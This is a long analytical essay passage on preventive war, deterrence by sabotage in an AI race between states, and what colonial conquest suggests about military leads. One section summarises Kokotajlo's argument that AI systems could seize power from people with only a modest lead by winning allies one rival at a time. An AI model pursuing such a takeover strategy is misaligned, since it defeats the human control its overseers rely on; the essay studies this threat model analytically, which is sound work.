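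Weak nations can also fight for reputation. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought losing wars to show that they are hard to subdue. Finland lost the Winter War and about a tenth of its territory, but the Soviet Union never annexed the rest.

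## Preventive war while the gap is opening

A state that is already far behind has nothing to gain from fighting, but a few years earlier it might have had an even chance of winning. If its government sees the gap opening, it may decide to fight before the gap grows too wide. Fearon points out that it may do so because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack.

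### When no deal can prevent the war

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that the outcome depends on how the size of the shift compares with the cost of war. In a simple version, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, share a prize, such as an oil field, that yields an income of 1 in every period. D would win a war with probability p now, but only p − Δ from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole income for good. Each state values income in the next period at a fraction δ of the same income today. The amounts below are averages per period, so the whole income forever is worth 1. On the same scale, a war costs cD to D and cR to R.

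If D fights now, it can expect p − cD. If it waits, the most that R can offer in the current period is the whole income, which is worth 1 − δ. From the next period on, R will not settle for less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − (p − Δ) − cR. That leaves D with at most p − Δ + cR in each later period. D therefore fights, whatever R offers, if

p − cD > (1 − δ) + δ(p − Δ + cR)

which is the same as

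δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + cD + δcR

When both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes Δ > cD + cR. No deal can then prevent a war if the shift in power is larger than the combined costs of fighting.

Let δ be 0.95, p be 0.5 and Δ be 0.4, so that D's chance of victory is about to fall from 50 to 10 percent.

| Cost of war to each state | δΔ | Right-hand side | War now is worth to D | Best peace is worth to D | Result |
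|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (conventional war) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.24 | War |
| 0.9 (nuclear retaliation) | 0.38 | 1.78 | −0.40 | 1.00 | Peace |

With conventional weapons, D attacks even if R offers it everything for one period. It would also attack after any expected fall of more than about 23 percentage points in its chance of victory. With nuclear retaliation, fighting is worse for D than surrender. No shift is large enough to make D attack, because its chance of victory starts at 50 percent and can fall by at most 50 points.

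Nuclear weapons give this protection only against attacks that are likely to end in nuclear war. Suppose D thinks that a limited strike carries a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war but would otherwise do D little harm. The expected loss is then 0.09, close to the loss from a conventional war in the table. If D also thinks the strike has an even chance of settling the contest, it again has reason to attack.

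A gap that opens slowly, over ten years rather than one, is much less dangerous because R has time to compensate D. Suppose D's chance of victory falls by 4 percentage points in each of ten periods, and R lets D keep all the income until the decline ends and a fifth of it afterwards. Peace is then worth about 0.52 to D, compared with 0.40 from war, and R also does better than by fighting.

### Who is tempted to strike

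A laggard might attack to stop the gap from opening, and the leader might attack to keep a lead that would otherwise fade. In the four-state example, the near rival is the laggard most likely to attack, because it could still do serious damage and has the most to lose by falling behind. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Its leaders knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild theirs and that an American oil embargo was draining their reserves.

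The leader can usually attack with fewer losses, and it can also threaten to attack. A state that is catching up generally does so by choice, for example by building a reactor or a data centre, so the leader can demand that it stop. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if the leader can see the project, the threat should be enough to stop it without a war. If the leader can't see whether there is a project, it may attack on suspicion. The more effective such attacks are, the more often the leader will attack states that have no such project. Debs and Monteiro's example is Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 partly to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

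### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American officials knew that their lead would fade. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that many of them, especially in the air force, took preventive war seriously, and that the idea lasted well into the 1950s. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for Americans to become "aggressors for peace". The government disowned the speech, and a week later President Truman said on the radio that the United States did not believe in preventive war. That September the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, after a newspaper quoted him as saying that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

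NSC 68, the US government's main strategy paper of 1950, considered a preventive attack and rejected it. It argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his administration's formal policy ruled out preventive war.

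The expected losses from a war help to explain these decisions. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. In the model's terms, the losses would have been high and the chance of a complete victory would have been modest. The Americans also expected the shift to come later than it did. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. By the time the government learned of its mistake, the monopoly was over, and each year of Soviet production increased the losses the United States could expect from attacking.

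The monopoly did not give the United States much leverage either. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, under which it would eventually give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It overcame the blockade with an airlift that lasted into 1949. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor used its position to force it to forgo nuclear weapons.

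A lead in AI might be more useful than fifty atomic bombs. The American monopoly did not make the American economy grow faster, and the bombs were useless in small disputes because nobody believed that the United States would use them. A leading state with AGI might be able to apply pressure in many smaller ways. But the American case shows that a government can see that it is losing a huge advantage, discuss a war to keep it, and decide against one.

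### Osirak and Iran

Israel acted on the same temptation on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq was about to start up. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the strike, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election that month and feared that a Labour government would not act. His government also argued that bombing the reactor after startup would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so it saw startup as a deadline for the strike.

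Israel lost no aircraft, but the strike did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The new programme had to use a slower, more difficult technical route, yet by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. It took that war and the inspections afterwards to dismantle the programme.

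On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the latter deep inside a mountain, and fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The attacks resemble the case Debs and Monteiro describe, in which a stronger state attacks because it cannot be sure what the weaker one will do next.

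Estimates of how long the June strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program differed widely. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was up to two years. In November 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it could no longer verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Before the attack it had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the June strikes.

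Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so their attackers could expect the consequences to be bearable. A leading state that wanted to stop a lagging state without nuclear weapons from developing advanced AI would be in a similar position. But AI would be harder to destroy than a reactor such as Iraq's Osirak, because a state can copy a trained model and hide the copy in another country.

### Four variables for AI

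In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would happen politically if progress toward AGI continued quickly. Their framework has four variables: the power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 430*).

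In the formula, Δ represents the expected shift and its speed. Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark infers that slow diffusion would be good for peace, because leaders who think they can still catch up have less reason to attack. China's present lag of a few months probably reduces its leaders' incentive to attack in this way, as long as growth stays slow.

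The second variable is whether an attack would work. The laboratories, data centres, power plants and chip factories behind American AI are spread over hundreds of sites, and an attacker would also have to deal with the trained models and the people who know how to make more of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks would work. Taiwan's chip factories are more concentrated and lie outside the leader's territory. A near rival could slow the leader there without bombing the leader's homeland, although it would also damage its own chip supply. Rendall et al. think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

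The expected harm from war restrains the two leading states more than any other variable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, and training a model looks harmless from outside. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They worry most about a case in which one side could plainly see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly. In the model, this case would combine a large, sudden shift in power with a government willing to gamble that a limited attack would stay limited.

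The fourth variable, the inevitability of conflict, explains why most states that fall behind never consider an attack. The American economy overtook Britain's in the nineteenth century, and the United States later had the atomic bomb while Britain did not, but British governments did not expect the Americans to use either advantage to destroy them. How much a declining state loses depends on what the stronger state will demand, and the formula assumes that the stronger state will demand all it can get. Japan, France and Canada may accept an American lead that China finds intolerable.

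Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. The formula suggests why this could be right. Before AGI exists, a laggard would have to start a dangerous war based on a forecast. Once one state has AGI, it knows what the technology is worth, and better weapons may reduce its losses in an attack. The American monopoly after 1945 is evidence against their view, since the United States had both the knowledge and the weapons and still let the Soviet Union catch up.

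### What leaders believe, and when they know

All four variables concern what leaders expect, and leaders may be wrong. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that AGI's actual capability and arrival time matter less for peace than what decision-makers believe about them. He lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: weapons nobody else can defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. A rival that believed in even one of these powers might attack to prevent another state from gaining it, even if the power was technically impossible.

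Disbelief can therefore lower the risk of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This also makes governments careless about AI escaping human control, the danger that most concerns Rendall and colleagues. Some in Washington have been less sceptical. In 2024 a commission advising Congress called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He adds that AI companies influence these beliefs more than the US government does, and that they have strong reasons to exaggerate because they need investors.

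Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the result and put it to better use. In that case an attack would be counterproductive, and spying would serve them much better. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government with that outlook expects a smaller shift in power than the American slogans imply.

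In her essay in Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives. States cannot count algorithms as they counted missiles, so each may assume the worst about the other. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving through it quickly, with enough openness that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and the amount of computing used. Once AGI exists, it could help governments predict how a rival would interpret a threat or a sanction.

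Kreps's argument addresses wars that begin in misjudgment. The commitment problem does not depend on misjudgment, and faster progress would make it worse even if it made the other side easier to assess. Openness could also show a government that it was about to lose. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay appears in the same collection, objects to speed because he expects hurried companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Kreps's proposal works best if the race is fast enough to end the uncertainty, is open enough to prevent surprise, and leaves no side far behind, but competing governments have little reason to ensure all three.

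### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, with methods ranging from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. In the terms of the model, the threat is meant to stop Δ from ever becoming large.

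Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI program can deter a bid for dominance only if states can notice the bid, agree roughly on what counts as one, and stop it without starting a nuclear war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, finds problems with each condition. It argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state that secretly reached superintelligence first might be able to block the sabotage. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a false alarm could lead to war.

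Some of these objections depend on how fast AI improves. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that if the takeoff to artificial superintelligence (ASI) lasted months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected jump, for example from a new algorithm, might not leave enough time. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small, uneven steps, which would leave rivals plenty of time for sabotage but no single step that would justify it.

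Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union were safe from each other, to the extent that they were, because neither could gain from striking first. Under MAIM, each side would keep the option of striking first. The comparison holds only if sabotage is so certain to succeed that nobody ever provokes it, and the disagreement over cyberattacks suggests that success is not that certain.

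States might sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Root assumes that sabotage benefits the state that carries it out, which Mazarr and his colleagues dispute.

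### Making an attack pointless

Mueller sorts the ways to avert attacks on AI development into three groups. A state can protect its AI by hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres and by keeping spare capacity. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology, so that they prefer peace to an attack.

Protection is expensive, the state must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, which could accept losing its own AI industry to destroy the leader's. A threat of nuclear retaliation against a minor cyberattack is hard to believe, and a victim may never learn who carried out a covert one. Reassurance depends on promises, which brings back the commitment problem. The approaches can also work against each other. Mueller mentions the idea of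 deliberately leaving American data centres vulnerable to reassure China, which would undo the effort to protect them. Dispersal and better ways of identifying attackers avoid this conflict because they threaten nobody.

Mazarr combines several of these measures as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, and each invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, they would make their infrastructure and societies hard to cripple. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust to rely on the promise alone. The plan also depends on the two countries staying roughly level, and a widening gap removes that condition.

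*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. In the Cold War, a nuclear force that could "ride out" an attack and still retaliate gave the enemy little reason to strike and its owner little reason to panic. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry able to survive attacks. Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever path AI takes, and their strategy is not a plan to win the race or slow it down.

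In the formula, resilience lowers the rival's chance of success, which makes war less attractive today. But dispersing data centres and building defences takes years, and a rival could conclude that it must strike before the work is finished. The safest time to do this work is therefore before anyone expects a decisive lead. Resilience also protects the leader more than anyone else. A laggard that can no longer interrupt the leader's progress has less reason to start a war, but it also loses one way of avoiding the leader's later demands.

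## Conquest: what colonial expansion shows about a lead in weapons

A lagging state that fails to stop the gap from opening has to live with a much stronger state. Most peoples in that position between 1500 and 1914 lost their independence, and people who argue that AI will bring conquest often start from these cases. They reason that Europeans conquered other peoples because they had better weapons, that a lead in AI would be at least as large as Europe's lead, and that a state with such a lead could therefore conquer the others.

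Historians disagree about how much of Europe's colonial expansion its lead in weapons explains, and the evidence from before 1800 looks very different from the evidence after. It is also unclear whether a lead in AI would resemble Europe's lead. A state may not want to conquer a country even if it can.

### Europe's growing share of the world

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) estimates that Europe controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. Europe itself makes up 8 percent. The 1800 figure is rough. When Hoffman recalculated it, he got 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they really controlled.

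On the lower figure, Europeans added 27 percentage points in the three centuries after Columbus and 49 in the next 114 years, about five times as fast. The industrial revolution accounts for much of the later surge, because it gave Europeans repeating rifles and steam gunboats. It can't account for the earlier conquests, because in 1800 it had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe.

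### Why European weapons kept improving

Gunpowder weapons came from China, and Chinese infantry fired in volleys about two centuries before European infantry did. Yet by the late seventeenth century Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman armies had all fallen behind European ones. Hoffman attributes this to European rulers fighting each other in what economists call a tournament, a contest in which everyone who hopes to win the prize puts in enormous effort. The prize was territory, money, glory or the defence of the faith.

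A simple version of such a contest has two rulers and a prize worth P. Going to war costs each ruler a fixed amount b, and ruler 1 then pays c₁ for each unit of military resources while ruler 2 pays c₂. A ruler's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources in the war. If each ruler makes the best reply to the other, together they use P / (c₁ + c₂) units, and ruler 1 expects to gain

P c₂² / (c₁ + c₂)² − b

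Suppose the prize P is 100 and the fixed cost b is 10. If both rulers pay 1 per unit, together they put 50 units into the war and each expects to gain 15. If ruler 2 instead pays 4 per unit, perhaps because its subjects resist taxes, it would expect to lose 6, so it stays out. In Hoffman's account, rulers improved their weapons by using them and learning from mistakes, so neither ruler's guns improve if the two never fight.

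Europe's rulers were well matched, close together and able to tax heavily. In the 1780s France spent over 7 percent of its national income on war and Britain 12 percent, well over twice the Chinese level. Eloranta (2016), reviewing *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, lists Hoffman's four conditions: frequent war, high and steady spending, heavy use of gunpowder weapons, and few obstacles to adopting improvements. China's emperors collected little tax and worried mainly about nomads. Japan had excellent gunpowder armies around 1600, and the history site HistoryNet rates its great battles of that time as equal to any in Europe. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country, they had nobody left to fight. India had constant wars and rulers who bought the newest weapons quickly, but most of the innovations came from the West.

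If the model is right, a state with no serious competitor has less reason to improve its weapons. In the four-state example, the leader's weapons would improve fastest while it competed with its near rival, and the laggards would then face weapons that two much stronger states had built to use on each other. This could happen without a war between the two. European weapons improved even faster in the nineteenth century, although Europe had fewer wars, because its states had learned to advance them through research. Progress in AI may depend less on rivalry between states than progress in cannons did, since private customers pay for much of AI's development.

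### Mexico, Peru and the Portuguese ports

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons. He entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out with heavy losses. By Hoffman's figures, he returned the next year with 904 Europeans and some 75,000 native allies. He also had thirteen small armed galleys. The city stood on an island in a lake, and the galleys defeated the Aztec canoes, protected soldiers on the causeways and cut off food. The city fell after a three-month siege.

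Francisco Pizarro had 167 men and no native allies when he ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. His men crushed a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, who paid them 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold before they executed him. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards with some native help held Cuzco for a year against an army of more than 100,000. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

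The Portuguese faced enemies in the Indian Ocean who also had guns. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, from defenders who outnumbered his men nearly twenty to one. His soldiers used pikes to turn back war elephants. The Portuguese immediately built a fortress there, and in 1568 it withstood a siege by a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies. Ships could supply such forts from the sea, so land armies had great trouble starving them out.

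Hoffman concludes that technology was decisive in all three places. He defines technology broadly, as everything that made victory more likely, including swords, lances, ships, forts, drill and the organisation of supplies.

### Weapons, allies and disease

The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman rejects this conclusion. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the things historians mean by a "military revolution" in Europe, such as new tactics and the modern state that grew up to pay for them. He argues that before the industrial revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful Asian and African states. His book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) adds disease in the Americas and control of the sea as causes. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary, Europeans gained control of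 the sea "by default" because the land powers of Asia took little interest in fighting or trading there.

Sharman has good evidence from the places where Europeans did badly. Kinkel (2019), reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, notes that European states sent large professional armies against only one non-European enemy, the Ottoman Empire, and lost to it more often than they won. King Sebastian of Portugal died in Morocco in 1578 along with much of his army. Hoffman himself mentions that the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola, and that tropical disease kept most Europeans out of Africa until the nineteenth century. In 1698 the Omanis took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa.

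The two scholars disagree most about the allies. Sharman argues that the native allies did most of the fighting, since 75,000 of them fought beside 904 Europeans. Hoffman replies that these peoples had been unable to beat the Aztecs by themselves. In his view, they joined Cortés because his men could break the Aztec lines and let their own numbers through, so the alliance is evidence that his weapons mattered. The events of 1520 and 1521 suggest that both the allies and the weapons were necessary. The Spaniards had much the same weapons when the Aztecs drove them out as when they returned and won. The main changes in between were that they gained more allies and the galleys arrived. Part of the dispute is about what counts as technology. Sharman credits discipline, planning and logistics with at least as much influence as superior weapons, and Hoffman counts all three as technology.

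Disease helped the invaders, though less directly than people often assume. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed the new emperor, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to fight for three months. In Peru an epidemic killed the Inca ruler and helped start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived, although Hoffman cites doubts that the disease was smallpox. The conquest itself caused much of the later fall in population, because war and forced labour broke up families. In both empires the invaders found a government that had recently lost its ruler, and people ready to side with them against it.

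Europeans exploited the same weakness in India, where disease gave them no advantage. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the battle. The company then drew on Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian state. It went on to take Mysore, helped by the Royal Navy's command of the sea. By then the British had a real lead in money and ships, even if their muskets were not much better than their enemies'.

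### When the lead became overwhelming

Scholars disagree far less about the nineteenth century. Kinkel accepts that industry gave Europeans an advantage in weapons between 1800 and 1950, though the older story dates that advantage to earlier centuries.

The First Opium War (1839–42) began after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had brought to Canton. Britain sent warships and steamers, among them the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, which could go upriver against the wind. Many Chinese soldiers still carried matchlock guns, spears or bows. The British force peaked at about 20,000 soldiers and sailors, against an empire of some 400 million people. Fewer than a hundred of the British force died in combat, though disease killed many more. Estimates of Chinese casualties run to about 20,000. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi, cutting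 the route that carried grain to Beijing. The emperor agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, open five ports to British trade and give up Hong Kong Island.

Britain wanted trade, which it could get from the existing government, so it didn't try to rule China. Eighteen years after the Treaty of Nanjing, British and French troops entered Beijing, burned the emperor's Summer Palace and left with another treaty.

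Sudan fared worse. The Mahdists, a religious movement that had driven out the Egyptian government, had ruled most of the country since 1885. On 2 September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener met them at Omdurman, near Khartoum. Kitchener had 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns, including those on his river steamers, according to *Battle of Omdurman* on the website British Battles. The Mahdists attacked across open ground and lost, and Britain controlled Sudan for the next half century.

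Two and a half years earlier, on 1 March 1896, an Italian army had fought the Ethiopians at Adwa with a very different result. The figures for Omdurman below come from British Battles and from the reference publisher EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, except for the Sudanese dead, an estimate from the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The figures for Adwa are common estimates, and those for the Ethiopian side are especially uncertain.

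| | Omdurman, 1898 | Adwa, 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| European-led army | 25,800, of whom 17,600 were Egyptian and Sudanese | About 17,700, of whom about 7,000 were African, mostly Eritrean |
| Opposing army | About 50,000 | About 100,000 |
| Weapons of the opposing army | Mainly spears, swords and outdated rifles | Mostly rifles, many of them modern, and some artillery |
| Dead in the European-led army | 48 | About 6,000 |
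| Dead in the opposing army | About 10,000 | Perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 |

The gap in weapons at Omdurman was recent. Hiram Maxim had invented his gun only fourteen years earlier, and Kitchener's British regiments carried a rifle that their army had adopted in 1888. His Egyptian and Sudanese battalions still had older single-shot rifles. The Mahdists fell behind because they had few ways of buying or making such weapons, whereas the Ethiopians had suppliers.

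### Ethiopia, Japan and Siam

Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, an interview with Hoffman, names only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as having escaped colonisation by 1914. The list omits Ethiopia and Siam (now Thailand), among others, and depends on what counts as escape. Turchin, in his review *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, objects that China and the Ottoman Empire were not truly independent by then.

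Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles from European dealers and governments. Italy also armed him, hoping to make him a dependent ally, but he used the weapons against Italy after it claimed a protectorate over his country. Better weapons were only part of the reason he won at Adwa in 1896. His army was more than five times the size of the Italian one, and the Italian columns lost touch with each other in the mountains overnight, so he could attack them one at a time. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

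The victory protected Ethiopia for about forty years. In October 1935 Italy invaded again with hundreds of aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months. Ethiopia had bought rifles in the 1880s and 1890s, but it had not built the industry or the air force to keep up.

Japan caught up with the Western powers militarily in about four decades. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Japanese officials had followed the Opium War through Dutch and Chinese reports, and in 1842 they had softened a standing order to fire on foreign ships. They signed treaties that gave foreigners trading rights, low tariffs and their own courts. After 1868 a new government hired foreign instructors, introduced conscription and built arsenals and shipyards. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia, which had badly underestimated its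 army and navy, in 1905. During those decades the Western powers wanted ports and trade more than they wanted Japanese land, and the United States spent four years fighting a civil war.

Siam never caught up with the European powers in weapons. Its kings signed the trade treaties Britain asked for, hired advisers from several European countries and reorganised their government. But in 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up what is now Laos. It later ceded western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. The core of the country survived largely because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other to leave the central river basin alone, since each preferred an independent Siam to one the other controlled.

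### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses colonial history to argue that a group can take over the world without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He was writing about AI systems seizing power from people, but the argument applies to states as well. The conquistadors won even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. In his view, their technology was better than their enemies', "but not that much better".

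He credits experience as well as technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. The Spaniards and Portuguese had practised on the Canary Islands and the African coast, and they knew which promises they could break. Atahualpa had never dealt with such people and walked into an ambush. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror defeats one rival, gains allies and uses them against the next, so it never has to face everyone at once.

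Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He first added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Another reader summed up the dispute as being about how much strength a society loses when it loses 90 percent of its people. The conquistadors' success is still astonishing if the society loses about 90 percent of its strength, but much less surprising if it loses nearly all of it because nobody is left to give orders or carry them out. Hoffman's account supports Kokotajlo on this narrow point, since large, organised armies did fight the Spaniards in both Mexico and Peru.

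The cases are weaker evidence than Kokotajlo suggests that a modest lead is enough for conquest. Albuquerque succeeded without the help of an epidemic or a civil war, but he seized ports and left the empires of Asia alone. The two expeditions that brought down empires were in the Americas, against armies without steel, horses or guns. Kokotajlo answers that this lead was smaller than it sounds. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was almost as good, and Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times. Even so, no Aztec smith could have copied a captured sword or cannon in the two years the war lasted. Small European forces didn't topple empires in the sixteenth century where the enemy already had guns and horses, as in Morocco and the Ottoman lands.

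The conquerors' lead in experience would also be hard to repeat, because every government today knows how Cortés and Clive won, just as Japan's officials knew what had happened to China. The leading state's AI might recover some of that advantage by studying another country's politics more closely than that country's own ministers can, and working out which general is ready to change sides.

### What this means for a non-nuclear laggard

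For a country such as Kenya or Peru, Omdurman is the closer comparison if the leader uses AI to design and build weapons that the laggard cannot obtain. The leader would not need two years of diplomacy, as the conquistadors did. The measured lag of a few months in AI models is little reassurance, since the Maxim gun was also new and anyone with money and a willing seller could buy one. The outcome would depend on whether the laggard has access to chips, drones and the factories that make them.

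Europeans needed local allies because there were so few Europeans. Even at Omdurman, two thirds of Kitchener's soldiers came from Egypt and Sudan. A united country could deny an invader this help, which is one reason a laggard with a loyal army and no separatist region has been harder to conquer than a divided one of the same size. AI could weaken that protection, because robots could do much of the fighting, carrying and guarding that 75,000 native soldiers did for Cortés. The leader would then need less help from people inside the country. It would still have to govern after the conquest, and Europeans usually did that through local rulers and often faced revolts.

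The time available for copying could shrink as well. Ethiopia under Menelik armed itself in about a decade, and Japan modernised in four. On Kokotajlo's estimate that a six-month lead in superhuman AI could equal fifty years of ordinary military progress, a laggard would have to do in half a year what took Japan forty, while the leader kept advancing. On slower forecasts the laggard is better placed than Menelik was, since it can download capable models for free, but its hardware supply is more exposed because the leader can stop selling chips in a day. The laggard would then depend on the near rival, as Menelik depended on France and Russia when he fell out with Italy.

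The near rival could also make things worse for a weaker state. Britain and France left Siam independent between them, but Britain sent Kitchener into Sudan partly to keep other powers away from the upper Nile, and within weeks of the battle he went upriver to confront a small French expedition at Fashoda. A laggard is in a position like Siam's if both leading states would rather see it neutral, but if it has a mineral deposit or a strait that either might seize first, it is in more danger than it would be in a world with only one great power.

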